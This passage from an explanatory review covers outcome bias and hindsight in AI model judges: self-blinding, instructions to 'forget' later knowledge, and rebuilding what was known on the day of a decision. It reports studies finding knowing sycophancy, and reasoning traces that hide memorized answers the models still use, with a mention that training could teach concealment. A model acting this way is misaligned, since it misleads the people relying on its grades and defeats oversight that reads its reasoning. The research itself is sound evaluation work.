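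If a careful agent would book a cancelled flight in 1 of 100 such cases and a careless agent in 20, this outcome multiplies the odds that the agent was careless by 20. A judge who began with even odds should now put the chance that the agent was careful at about 5% and lower the grade. The missed connection gives no reason to lower the grade, because the first flight was equally likely to be late whoever made the booking.

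A good judge would show almost no difference in the missed-connection test and a large one in the cancelled-flight test. A judge that ignored all endings would show no difference in either test, and one that lowered its grades after any bad ending would show a similar difference in both.

The records should include poor decisions as well as sound ones, because a grade near the top of the scale has little room to rise after a good outcome. The extra sentence should always appear in the same place, because Brown and colleagues found their false note had about half as much effect in the middle of a run as in the instructions or at the end.

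The number of different records matters more than the number of repeated requests. If the difference between endings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across records, 100 records would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points. Asking the judge about the same flight 1,000 times would measure only its bias about that flight. For the same reason, Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on their 20 texts, although they had more than 185,000 answers.

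New cases would be a better guide than the heart operation to how a model grades real work. The heart operation case has been in print since 1988, so a model may recognize it as a test of outcome bias and give the textbook answer. It would still be a convenient first case, because researchers already know how much its outcome changes people's ratings.

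## Hiding the outcome from a model judge

A hospital that wants a blind review has to find a doctor who hasn't heard how the case ended, but anyone using a model judge can send a new request that leaves out the outcome. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares this approach with telling a model to ignore what it has read.

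A model told to ignore a fact in its prompt has to work out what it would have answered without that fact. Christian and Mazor use the term self-blinding for an alternative in which the model sends the question, without the fact, to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer before giving its own.

### Ignoring a fact and never receiving it

The first task concerned race and gender. In 65 short cases, such as a loan application or a promotion, a model made a yes-or-no decision about a person, and "yes" always favoured that person. Each case had nine versions. Eight covered the combinations of two genders and four races, and the ninth mentioned neither. The model's answer to the ninth version is its decision when blind to race and gender.

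Christian and Mazor measured how far the other answers were from the blind one in log-odds. One unit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7, enough to move a model from 50% to 73%. These are the average distances for the two models they tested, both now old:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case, with no instruction about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
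| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The question of what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case, then a clean version, with an instruction to consider only the clean one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from the blind answers. Asking the model to imagine that it didn't know the outcome, much as Fischhoff asked his students to do, moved them the furthest. Supplying a version without the outcome didn't solve the problem either, because the original was still in the conversation.

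These distances can overstate the practical effect, since a model that is already 99% sure can move three units and still give the same answer. The one-line instructions also narrowed the average gaps between groups, although both models still favoured Black people with every instruction. The instructions could overcorrect in individual cases. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship, but favoured women when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

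### Whether models ask for the blind view and follow it

Christian and Mazor then gave both models a tool for questioning a fresh copy of themselves. With no instruction about bias, GPT-4.1 used it 3% of the time and Qwen almost never did. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

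The models also made mistakes in what they sent to their copies. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either to its copy, but its pronouns revealed the person's gender in 33% of calls, and Qwen's did so in 78%. Some calls left out the question itself, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

The researchers removed the details themselves to test whether a model would follow a properly blind answer. Both models then adopted the copy's answer in the great majority of cases. This brought their decisions closer to the blind ones than any instruction had, and left no significant preference for any group.

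The second task tested sycophancy, here the tendency to side with the user. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about cleaning, and chose a side. Labelling a side as the user's raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.3 units and Qwen's by 16.1. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user by 5.9 units, while Qwen still strongly favoured the user.

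Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with letters in the blind copy's prompt. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 79% of the time, more often when that answer favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen showed a similar tendency. Some sycophancy therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone, and Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. For grading, it is safer to record the blind copy's grade than to let an informed model overrule it.

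Neither task involved outcomes, so applying these results to hindsight is an inference. Part of that inference is secure, because a copy can't use a fact it has no access to. But an outcome may be harder to remove than a person's race, since traces of it can appear throughout a record. Instructions may also work better for outcomes, or on newer models. In Jhang's experiment, an instruction to set the outcome aside almost eliminated a 46-point shift in GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates.

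*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with outcomes. The researchers had agents write tests for known software bugs, then ran each test once on the faulty code. A judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the quality of the work in 1,255 agent runs, with and without seeing the test's result on the faulty code. The researchers compared its ratings with a stricter result that the judge never saw, which included whether the test passed once the bug was fixed.

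Given one run that met the stricter standard and one that didn't, the judge rated the successful run higher about 73% of the time without seeing the first result and 83% after seeing it. This doesn't mean the judge had become better at assessing the work, because the first result alone ruled out 533 runs that couldn't meet the stricter standard. Showing the judge the real fix instead made no clear difference. Since the disclosed results were all true, the experiment can't measure how far bad luck would lower a rating.

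### A procedure for grading a decision blind

These findings suggest a procedure for grading a decision from its record, though nobody seems to have tested all of it together:

1. Cut the record at the moment of decision, keeping the decision and everything available before it.
2. Remove later messages, and restore any earlier entry that someone has since edited.
3. Check what remains for clues to the ending.
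4. Have the judge grade the decision in a fresh context, several times.
5. Lock the grades and the reasons for them.
6. Reveal the outcome.
7. Have the judge grade the decision again.
8. Report both grades and the difference between them.

Suppose an agent that handles bookings for a small theatre has to decide on Tuesday whether to hire a marquee for Saturday's outdoor show. The marquee costs 900 dollars. Without it, rain would force the theatre to refund 4,000 dollars of tickets, and the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain. The expected loss without the marquee is 400 dollars, so the agent reasonably decides not to hire it, but on Saturday it rains.

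A program cuts the log just after the decision, which removes the manager's Sunday complaint. The task's title still reveals the outcome, because somebody renamed it "Saturday show (refunds)" after the rain, so the program restores the original title from the edit history. A program, or at least a separate model, should do this work because Christian and Mazor's models did badly when the original text stayed in their conversation.

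To check for clues, another model reads the cut record and estimates the chance that it rained. The forecast supports an answer near 10%, so an answer of 80% would suggest that a clue remains. The theatre should also submit decisions that ended well, so that receiving a record doesn't itself suggest a bad outcome.

The judge's instructions also need checking for clues. An audit described in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) found that a panel of model judges had been reading the average human score for each item as they marked models' answers. The researchers removed that figure, had the panel mark the same answers again, and compared the results. Writing style is harder to remove, and *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) warns that a judge might use it to recognize the author of an unlabelled text.

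The judge grades the theatre agent in five fresh requests, none of which contains an earlier grade. It gives 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10, an average of 7.8. *Counsel* also keeps its judge's verdicts on earlier steps out of later prompts.

The theatre can lock the grades by saving them and the reasons for them in a dated file that nobody can alter. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* proposes a stricter method for judges that compare models, in which the judges commit their scores to a shared digital ledger before anyone discloses which model wrote what.

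Some evidence suggests that a model judge's verdict is more stable when the judge has to write down its reasons first and score only from them. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare pairs of summaries with false labels for the type of system that wrote each one, then showed them the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Judges that first wrote notes quoting the text, then scored only from those notes, changed it in 5% to 22%. In most of the experiments, the pairs were paraphrases of equal quality, and judges that scored from notes usually called them a tie when they saw no labels. The study reports no margins of error, and it tested the effect of labels, not of knowing an outcome.

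The judge then grades the theatre's decision in five new requests that include the rain but not the first grades, and the average falls by 2.6 points to 5.2. The blind grades varied by only one point, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the drop. In its new reasons, the judge criticizes the agent for underestimating the weather but identifies no mistake in the log. The theatre should keep the blind average of 7.8.

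Suppose one of the new reasons had instead been that the agent read the forecast for a town of the same name in another state. That mistake was already in the log on Tuesday, and anyone can check it, so it would justify a lower grade.

### What a blind judge still has to see

Blinding should remove only the information that came after the decision. If it also removed Tuesday's forecast, for example, the judge couldn't tell whether going without a marquee was sensible or reckless.

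In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

A stronger judge doesn't make up for missing material. The researchers had three judges decide whether documents supported 1,100 claims. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to 80% with them.

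Acting on feedback from a judge that lacks the material can also make work worse. In further experiments, models revised their answers after a judge's feedback, and automatic checks scored the revisions. These are the percentages correct before and after one round, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

| | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
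| After feedback from a judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| After feedback from a judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| After an instruction to revise, with no feedback | 87 | 74 | 69 |

The judge did not see the instructions in the first task, the source text in the second, or the problem itself in the third. Revising answers with its feedback lowered scores on the first two tasks, while the drop on the third, arithmetic, was within the margin of error. The harm was clearest on the instruction task, where the revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the original answers had met. In a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round and to 68% after three.

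On question answering, the judge's feedback was not clearly more harmful than simply asking for a revision. But with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, feedback lowered the scores on all three tasks when the judge didn't have the material and raised them when it did.

These judges lacked information that the models doing the work had, or that the models' answers had to respect. Withholding an outcome is different because the decision-maker could not have known it. Where to cut the record should therefore depend on when information became available, not on whether it helps the judge.

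Available information includes anything the decision-maker could reasonably have found out. Suppose the marquee company's website said on Tuesday that customers could cancel for free until Friday, and the agent never looked. The judge needs those terms, marked as available but unread, because the agent could have booked the marquee and waited for a better forecast.

### When the judge already knows the ending

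Cutting the outcome from the record works only if the judge has no other source for it. A fresh copy of a model has no access to the earlier conversation but retains what it learned in training. If it grades NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, removing every page written after the launch won't hide the shuttle's destruction. Removing the names may not help either, because the cold morning and the engineers' worries about the rocket seals identify the case.

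A prompt may lead a model judge to recall an outcome that the prompt doesn't state. In another experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge without the source text wrongly faulted 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and judge by it, though the two prompts also differed in wording. A decision record could similarly lead a judge to recall a famous outcome.

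The check for clues can help detect whether a model remembers the case. If the model is much more confident about the outcome than the record justifies, either the text contains a clue or the model remembers what happened. Deleting more text will help only if the problem is a clue. The model is unlikely to remember a case from the theatre's private log as long as nobody has published the log.

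## Telling a model to forget what happened after a date

If a model judge's training data included how a case ended, the easiest remedy is an instruction such as "Use only what was known before 1 January 2023." Researchers call the model's attempt to comply *simulated ignorance*. This is harder than setting aside an outcome stated in the prompt, as Jhang's models had to do, because there is no specific sentence for the model to ignore.

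### Old questions and new ones

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before April 2024, the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably seen them in training. The answers to the rest became known after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model should have known them.

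The prompt told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that obeyed completely would be equally ignorant of both sets of answers. Li and colleagues therefore measured the difference in average Brier scores,

$$\Delta=\bar B_{\text{new questions}}-\bar B_{\text{old questions}},$$

which should be about zero if the instruction works. A positive value means that the models did better on questions whose answers they were supposed to have forgotten.

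Without the instruction, the models seem to have averaged about 0.11 on the old questions. They averaged 0.24 on the new ones, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two. On these averages, it raised the score on the old questions to about 0.17, whereas models that really did not know the outcomes would have scored about 0.24.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models memorize elections and wars more firmly because so many people write about them. If so, the instruction would work worst on famous decisions, such as the *Challenger* launch.

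### Whether the new questions were harder

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this by looking at how Metaculus users did, counting only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, a gap of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which seems to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the models still had a gap of about 0.07, roughly six times the human gap.

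This comparison does not control for how far ahead the model has to forecast. Even a model that really reasoned from 1 January 2023 should do somewhat worse on the new questions, because it would be forecasting at least two years ahead on those and at most about 15 months ahead on the old ones.

Giving two models the same questions controls for question difficulty. Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's September 2024 cutoff. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek isn't the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

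Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Because the cutoffs fall on different dates, harder questions can't easily explain both changes, though two models are a small sample.

### Clean reasoning, leaked answers

Someone who suspects a model of using later knowledge might read its *trace*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o search the traces for information that nobody could have known before 2023. It found no such information in 98.8% of traces from the three reasoning models, those trained to reason at length, and in 98.2% of traces from the other six models. Human readers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36 traces.

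The reasoning models nevertheless had a larger gap than the other models, 0.086 against 0.064. When the prompt asked every model to reason step by step, the gaps were 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare within a year and that a rough starting estimate might be 10% to 20%. It then answered 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A forecaster with no knowledge of 2023 might also have gone down to 4%, so this answer alone doesn't prove that the model used such knowledge. That leakage can be detected only by averaging over many questions.

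Li and colleagues think that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that follows instructions, so the models learn to justify a memorized answer without mentioning that it was memorized. They did not test this explanation. The reasoning models may also have memorized more, since the size of the gap depends on both how much a model has memorized and how well it avoids using it. Either way, a reasoning trace that doesn't mention memorized information is poor evidence that the model isn't using any.

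### Facts, meanings and consequences

An instruction to forget works better on some kinds of knowledge than on others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of questions with an invented knowledge cutoff. The instruction counted as successful if it moved a model towards the answer that fitted the earlier date.

| What the model had to forget | Example | Average success |
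|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A word's newer meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affects the answer | In what year will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify that its usual answer depends on an event after 2018. A judge of past decisions often has to do the same, because someone who asks whether an airline was wise to order fifty aircraft in 2019 has no reason to mention the pandemic.

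Two reasoning models did much better on this last set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with no more than about 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the tests measure different things. Here the model chose between two answers, so it could succeed by working out which one the exercise called for, even if it still remembered the other. Li's scores also change when a remembered outcome only moves a forecast from 15% to 4%.

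A follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), gives these questions four answer options. It reports separately how often a model avoids the answer that depends on later knowledge and how often it also picks the right one.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the best wording also depends on the task. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on four tasks. For the two tasks that asked about a single event, it first confirmed that the model had memorized the answer, since otherwise the model could not leak it.

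In one task, the models had to predict a company's share price a year ahead. Liu and colleagues counted a leak when the prediction missed the real price by less than 3% of the starting price. GPT-4o leaked in 87% of cases when the prompt only told it to suppose that it was a certain date, and in 7% when the prompt also forbade using later information. But the average gap between its predictions and those of professional analysts rose from 72 to 491 dollars, so the instruction reduced the leaks partly by making the forecasts implausible. Gemini's leakage fell from 36% to 6% with little change in the quality of its predictions.

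Another task was to give the exact dates of some 300 events that nobody could have predicted, such as the wreck of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*. Even with the explicit instruction, GPT-4o gave the true date 38% of the time when the cutoff was a week before the event. The figure was 9.5% with a cutoff a month before and 3.5% with a cutoff a year before. This is a problem for grading because many outcomes follow within days of the decision. For example, a patient may die on the day the surgeon decides to operate.

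Asking the models to check their own answers for later information usually worked best on dates. It reduced Gemini's leakage at one week from 97% to 20%. But checking made almost no difference on a task that asked for facts about a topic. When the models had to list research papers published before a cutoff, no method brought leakage below 38%.

### What the date itself does

An instruction to forget has to name a date, and the date can trigger the model's recall of what happened. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) used false dates to check whether models follow cutoff instructions when they forecast the economy. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, used four versions of each prompt, one with a false date, to find out what causes later information to leak into the answers.

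Jia gave 15 models a month's figures on the American economy, as published at the time, and asked for eight trading ideas, each with a predicted direction. The figures covered 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. Each prompt came in four versions:

- *Date shown:* the figures, the date and some context that could identify the period.
- *Date only:* the figures and the date, without that context.
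- *Date masked:* the figures alone.
- *False date:* the figures with a date 66 months away from the true one, which is the distance between the crisis of September 2008 and the calm of March 2014.

For each version, Jia took the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as March 2020, and subtracted the share in 36 calm months. Call the result the pessimism gap. Two subtractions then separate the triggers:

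$$\text{effect of the date}=\text{Gap}_{\text{date only}}-\text{Gap}_{\text{masked}},$$

$$\text{effect of the context}=\text{Gap}_{\text{date shown}}-\text{Gap}_{\text{date only}}.$$

For GPT-5.4-mini, the date added 14.4 percentage points and the context another 19.4. A researcher who compared only the full prompt with the masked one would have found a 33.8-point difference and might have attributed all of it to the date. For 13 of the 15 models, though, adding the context to the date had no detectable effect.

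The false date tests whether the pessimism comes from the figures or from the date label. Jia sorted the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, once by the false date and once by the true one. If a model is pessimistic about ordinary figures because they are labelled September 2008, the gap between crisis and calm months will be wider when the answers are sorted by the false date.

Adding the date widened the pessimism gaps of all six 2026 models by 14 to 33 points, and their pessimism also followed the false dates. Four of the five 2025 models reacted to the date, but none of the three 2024 models with usable results did. Jia can't say what caused the difference, because the models that react are both newer and trained on more recent text.

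This reaction isn't always hindsight. By October 2008, anyone who followed the news knew that Lehman Brothers had failed, even if the economic figures didn't yet show the damage, so some pessimism about that month was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Jia therefore claims only that the date brings out knowledge of the period, which need not be a memory of the outcome.

Removing the date is not a reliable remedy. GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every month through 2024 when shown only the masked figures, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 95% of those months. A strong model judge could probably also date many decision records from prices or product names.

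### Where a model's knowledge really ends

Users often rely on a developer's stated cutoff to decide which outcomes a model can't know. Jia instead measured an *effective cutoff* by giving each model only a date and asking what happened next. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the model still tends to recall the outcome.

For seven models, Jia could compare the date when recall ended with the cutoff date stated by the developer. Recall ended three to eight months before the stated date for five of them. For example, OpenAI gives December 2025 for GPT-5.5, but the model's recall on this task ended in June 2025. Recall matched the stated date for one model and went a month beyond it for another.

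*Dated Data* (2024) traces such differences to how developers assemble training text. A collection of web pages labelled with one month also contains many older pages. Duplicate filters miss some near-identical copies, so older versions of a page can outnumber the latest one. Another likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so events from the last few months before a cutoff have had little coverage.

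The effective cutoff also depends on the test. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which looks for the point where a model's knowledge of news events drops off, puts the likely cutoff of Llama 3.1 at October 2023. Jia's economic questions put the cutoff of the 70-billion-parameter version at December 2023, the date its developer states.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff date, and recommends using the model's release date as a safe upper limit. Someone who needs a judge that can't remember the outcome should therefore choose decisions whose outcomes came after the model's release.

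A test of whether a model obeys an instruction to forget should instead use events from well before the model's effective cutoff, because a model will appear to obey if it never learned about the events. Li and colleagues used stated cutoffs to decide which questions were old. If some of their models had effective cutoffs earlier than the stated ones, those models didn't know some of the "old" answers, and the true leakage is larger than the study found.

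### Training a model to criticize its own leaks

If wording alone doesn't work, training might. *Machine unlearning* removes chosen facts from a model permanently, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, point out that this doesn't fit the problem. A judge has to ignore the pandemic when grading a decision from 2019 but needs to know about it when grading one from 2021, so the model must keep the fact and learn when not to use it.

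In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to use criticism to teach models to ignore what happened after a cutoff date. GPT-5.4, acting as the teacher, is given a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer. It explains whether the answer uses later knowledge, then marks it right or wrong. In one example, the cutoff is 10 June 2018 and the question asks when rescuers brought twelve boys out of a flooded cave in Thailand. The answer "10 July 2018" is true, but the teacher marks it wrong because the rescue had not happened by the cutoff.

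Two small models then learned to write such critiques themselves. They never practised giving the final answers, but in the test they had to answer directly, with no critique. Ding and colleagues compared them with models that had learned to copy acceptable answers. These are the percentages of leaked answers about the dates of events, and of leaked claims in short lists of facts about a topic:

| Model and method | Dates of events | Facts about a topic |
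|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.75 | 21.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, copying answers | 35.50 | 20.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, learning critiques | 0.75 | 14.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 69.80 | 23.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, copying answers | 20.75 | 16.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, learning critiques | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.25 | 13.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.50 | 16.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.00 | 15.75 |

Averaged over the two tasks, learning critiques reduced leakage by 41.89 percentage points in the smaller model and 37.79 in the larger one. Most of the reduction came from the questions about dates, which were easy to pass because every cutoff fell before the event, so "I don't know" was always an acceptable answer. A model that had learned to say this about every date would leak nothing, and the test had no way to detect it.

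The lists of facts are better evidence, because Ding and colleagues also measured the share of claims that were true and already known at the cutoff. For the smaller model, this share rose from 62% to 66% while leakage fell, so the model wasn't just producing fewer claims. When the critiques covered only whether a claim was true, and not its date, leakage stayed at 22%, about the same as with no training. Even with the full method, 12% to 14% of claims came from after the cutoff.

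Both tests count only what appears explicitly in a model's text. A model could pass them while a remembered result still influences its forecast, as happened with Li's models when their reasoning traces showed no leaks. Training against visible leaks might teach a model to hide them, and Ding and colleagues mention deliberate concealment as a possible misuse of their work.

Zhang and Stadie's method uses rewards instead of written critiques. It rewards a model for doing the task well only after the model has stopped making claims about events after the cutoff. They offer a proof that training steadily reduces leakage, but this proof too concerns the claims that a model makes. If doing the task well means being right about past events, the reward for it could favour a model that uses its memory without mentioning it. Models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as those in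 *DatedGPT* (2026), avoid this problem because they have no knowledge of later events.

### From forecasts to grades

These experiments tested forecasts, factual answers and trading ideas. None had a model grade somebody else's decision, so we can only infer that a judge told to forget would still be influenced by what it remembers.

The inference is reasonable because a grade often depends on a forecast. Suppose an aid agency decided in January 2023 to prepare for a ceasefire in Ukraine that year, and preparing was worth the money only if the chance of a ceasefire was above 10%. A judge that put the chance at 15% would approve. If knowing how the war went lowered its estimate to 4%, it would fault the agency, and its stated reasons might mention nothing that happened after January 2023.

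The effect on grades could also be smaller or larger than the effect on forecasts. Court judges who overestimated the odds that a search would succeed still ruled much as other judges did on whether it was lawful. A model judge might likewise rely on features of the record that don't depend on the odds. But outcome bias could lower a grade even when the judge estimates the odds correctly.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges tend to fall back on their own knowledge when it contradicts the reference answer they are given. This problem did not appear when a substituted reference agreed with their own answer. The result is evidence that a judge's memory can override its prompt, although the judges were marking factual answers rather than grading decisions.

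In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a model judge scored the decisions of simulated companies in past eras and also wrote the briefing for each new era. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 hypertext proposal at the physics laboratory CERN that led to the World Wide Web. The proposal was fair to include, but a writer who did not know what came of it might have left it out. Hindsight could similarly affect which entries in a record a judge treats as important, even if the judge has been told to forget later events. The scoring rules also gave credit for avoiding hindsight, which rewarded companies for saying little about the future, much as Ding's questions about dates rewarded "I don't know".

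A direct test could adapt Li's method. A researcher would collect decisions that turned out well or badly, remove the outcomes from the records and tell the judge to use only what was known at the time. Some decisions should be old enough that their outcomes are well within the judge's memory, and others recent enough that their outcomes came after its release. For the recent decisions, any difference in grades between good and bad outcomes must come from the records, since careful decisions tend to turn out better. If that difference were half a point for the recent decisions and 1.5 points for the old ones, the extra point could be the effect of memory.

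It could also mean that the old records reveal more about the quality of the decisions. Li and colleagues answered a similar objection by giving the same questions to two models with different cutoffs, and a researcher could do the same with these decisions. If only the judge trained on the outcomes shows the extra point, differences between the records can't explain it.

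## Rebuilding what could be known on the day of the decision

Telling a model to forget what happened later does not remove that knowledge. The alternative is to give the judge only material that existed on the day of the decision, and to choose a judge that has no knowledge from after that day. Both are difficult because dates on documents are often wrong, and people revise figures and web pages without keeping the old versions.

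### When something happened and when anyone could know it

Every item in a record has an *event time*, when the thing it describes happened, and an *availability time*, the earliest moment at which somebody could have known it. The *query time* is the moment the decision-maker had to decide. An item *x* may enter the reconstruction only if it was available by the query time:

$$K(t_q)=\{x : t_a(x)\le t_q\}.$$

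*K* is everything anyone could have known at the query time *t<sub>q</sub>*, and *t<sub>a</sub>* is the time at which a piece of information became available. For example, if the statistics office published January's unemployment rate in the second week of February, someone who decided on 3 February could not have used it.

*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses query and availability times to audit a standard test of prediction methods. One task in the test is to predict how a person's listening will divide among music genres. The paper defines a figure's availability time as the moment when everything the figure summarizes has happened. For a published statistic, the availability time must also include the delay before publication.

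As the test proceeds, it gives each method the correct answers to earlier questions. In three of the four datasets, an answer summarizes a day about five days after its date stamp, but the test releases it almost immediately. Methods that rely on past answers can therefore use information from several days in the future. When Wang and colleagues withheld each answer until it would have been available, those methods' scores fell by 3% to 17%, and the rankings changed.

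The fourth dataset covered farm trade between countries and dated each trade only by year. A simple counter that learned nothing scored a perfect 1.000 because its counts included the trades it was supposed to predict. Its score fell to 0.855 when it counted only trades from earlier years.

A decision record that gives dates but not times can let in information that arrived after the decision. Suppose a surgeon operates at ten in the morning and the laboratory reports a blood test at four in the afternoon. If the file gives only the day, a program that keeps everything dated up to that day will include the blood test. Leaving out everything from that day would exclude the blood test, but also the scan that the surgeon read at eight. Whoever prepares the record needs the times as well as the dates.

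### The first figure and the revised one

Statistics offices publish early estimates and revise them as more reports come in. A *vintage* is a set of figures as it stood on a particular date. ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps old vintages of economic data, so a reviewer can look up the estimate of a quarter's growth that was available on the day of a decision.

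In an invented example, a state government has to decide on 5 February whether to spend 40 million dollars on an emergency jobs program. The program is worth 100 million dollars if the economy is in recession and nothing otherwise, so the government should spend the money only if the chance of a recession is above 40%. It decides not to. These are the two vintages of the growth figure for October to December:

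| Vintage | Growth, annual rate | Chance of recession | Average net benefit of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 30 January | −0.5% | 30% | −$10 million |
| Published 30 July | −4.0% | 90% | +$50 million |

Refusing was the better choice given the January figure, the only one available when the government decided. A judge who uses the July figure would instead conclude that the government ignored a collapsing economy. Sorting the data by the quarter it describes would not prevent this mistake, because both figures describe the same quarter.

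The government should also have known that first estimates change, so the 30% chance of a recession has to be based on how often earlier first estimates of about −0.5% had turned out to fall within one. An official who treated the estimate as exact and put the chance at 5% would deserve criticism even if the estimate had not been revised in July.

Original figures can be hard to recover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of Enron, the American energy company, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original numbers. Someone who used such a database to review an investor's decision to buy Enron shares in 2000 would be using earnings that nobody had reported at the time.

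*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) shows how much revisions can distort a comparison. Aygün and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that ERA, an AI system that writes scientific software, forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations in the 2024/25 season 11% better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's forecasters had worked with each week's figures as they first appeared, while ERA had the corrected ones.

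Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure was later revised. ERA and the CDC did equally well where the revision was 1% or less, but ERA was 31% better where it was more than a quarter. The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference. A substantially revised version of ERA ranked first in real-time forecasting the following season, so the leakage doesn't show that the approach was bad. But the leakage did make careful forecasters look worse than they were, and a judge who has corrected figures could make the same mistake about any official who had to act on early ones.

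### Frozen pages and live search

Web pages change too, usually without a record of earlier versions. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) saved pages in advance for *Bench to the Future*. Their organization, FutureSearch, builds forecasting agents and tests them by *pastcasting*, in which an agent forecasts a past event using only information that existed before it happened. According to *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, the original collection had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages saved when FutureSearch created the question. The third edition has more than 1,900 questions, and FutureSearch gives agents a search engine that covers only the saved pages.

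Even if every saved page predates the decision, the order in which a search returns them can hint at what happened later. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, note that the first *Bench to the Future* used live Google search to rank its saved pages, so today's idea of relevance could affect what an agent saw first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from ordinary Google search. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Ranking pages by simple word counts avoids this problem but usually gives worse results.

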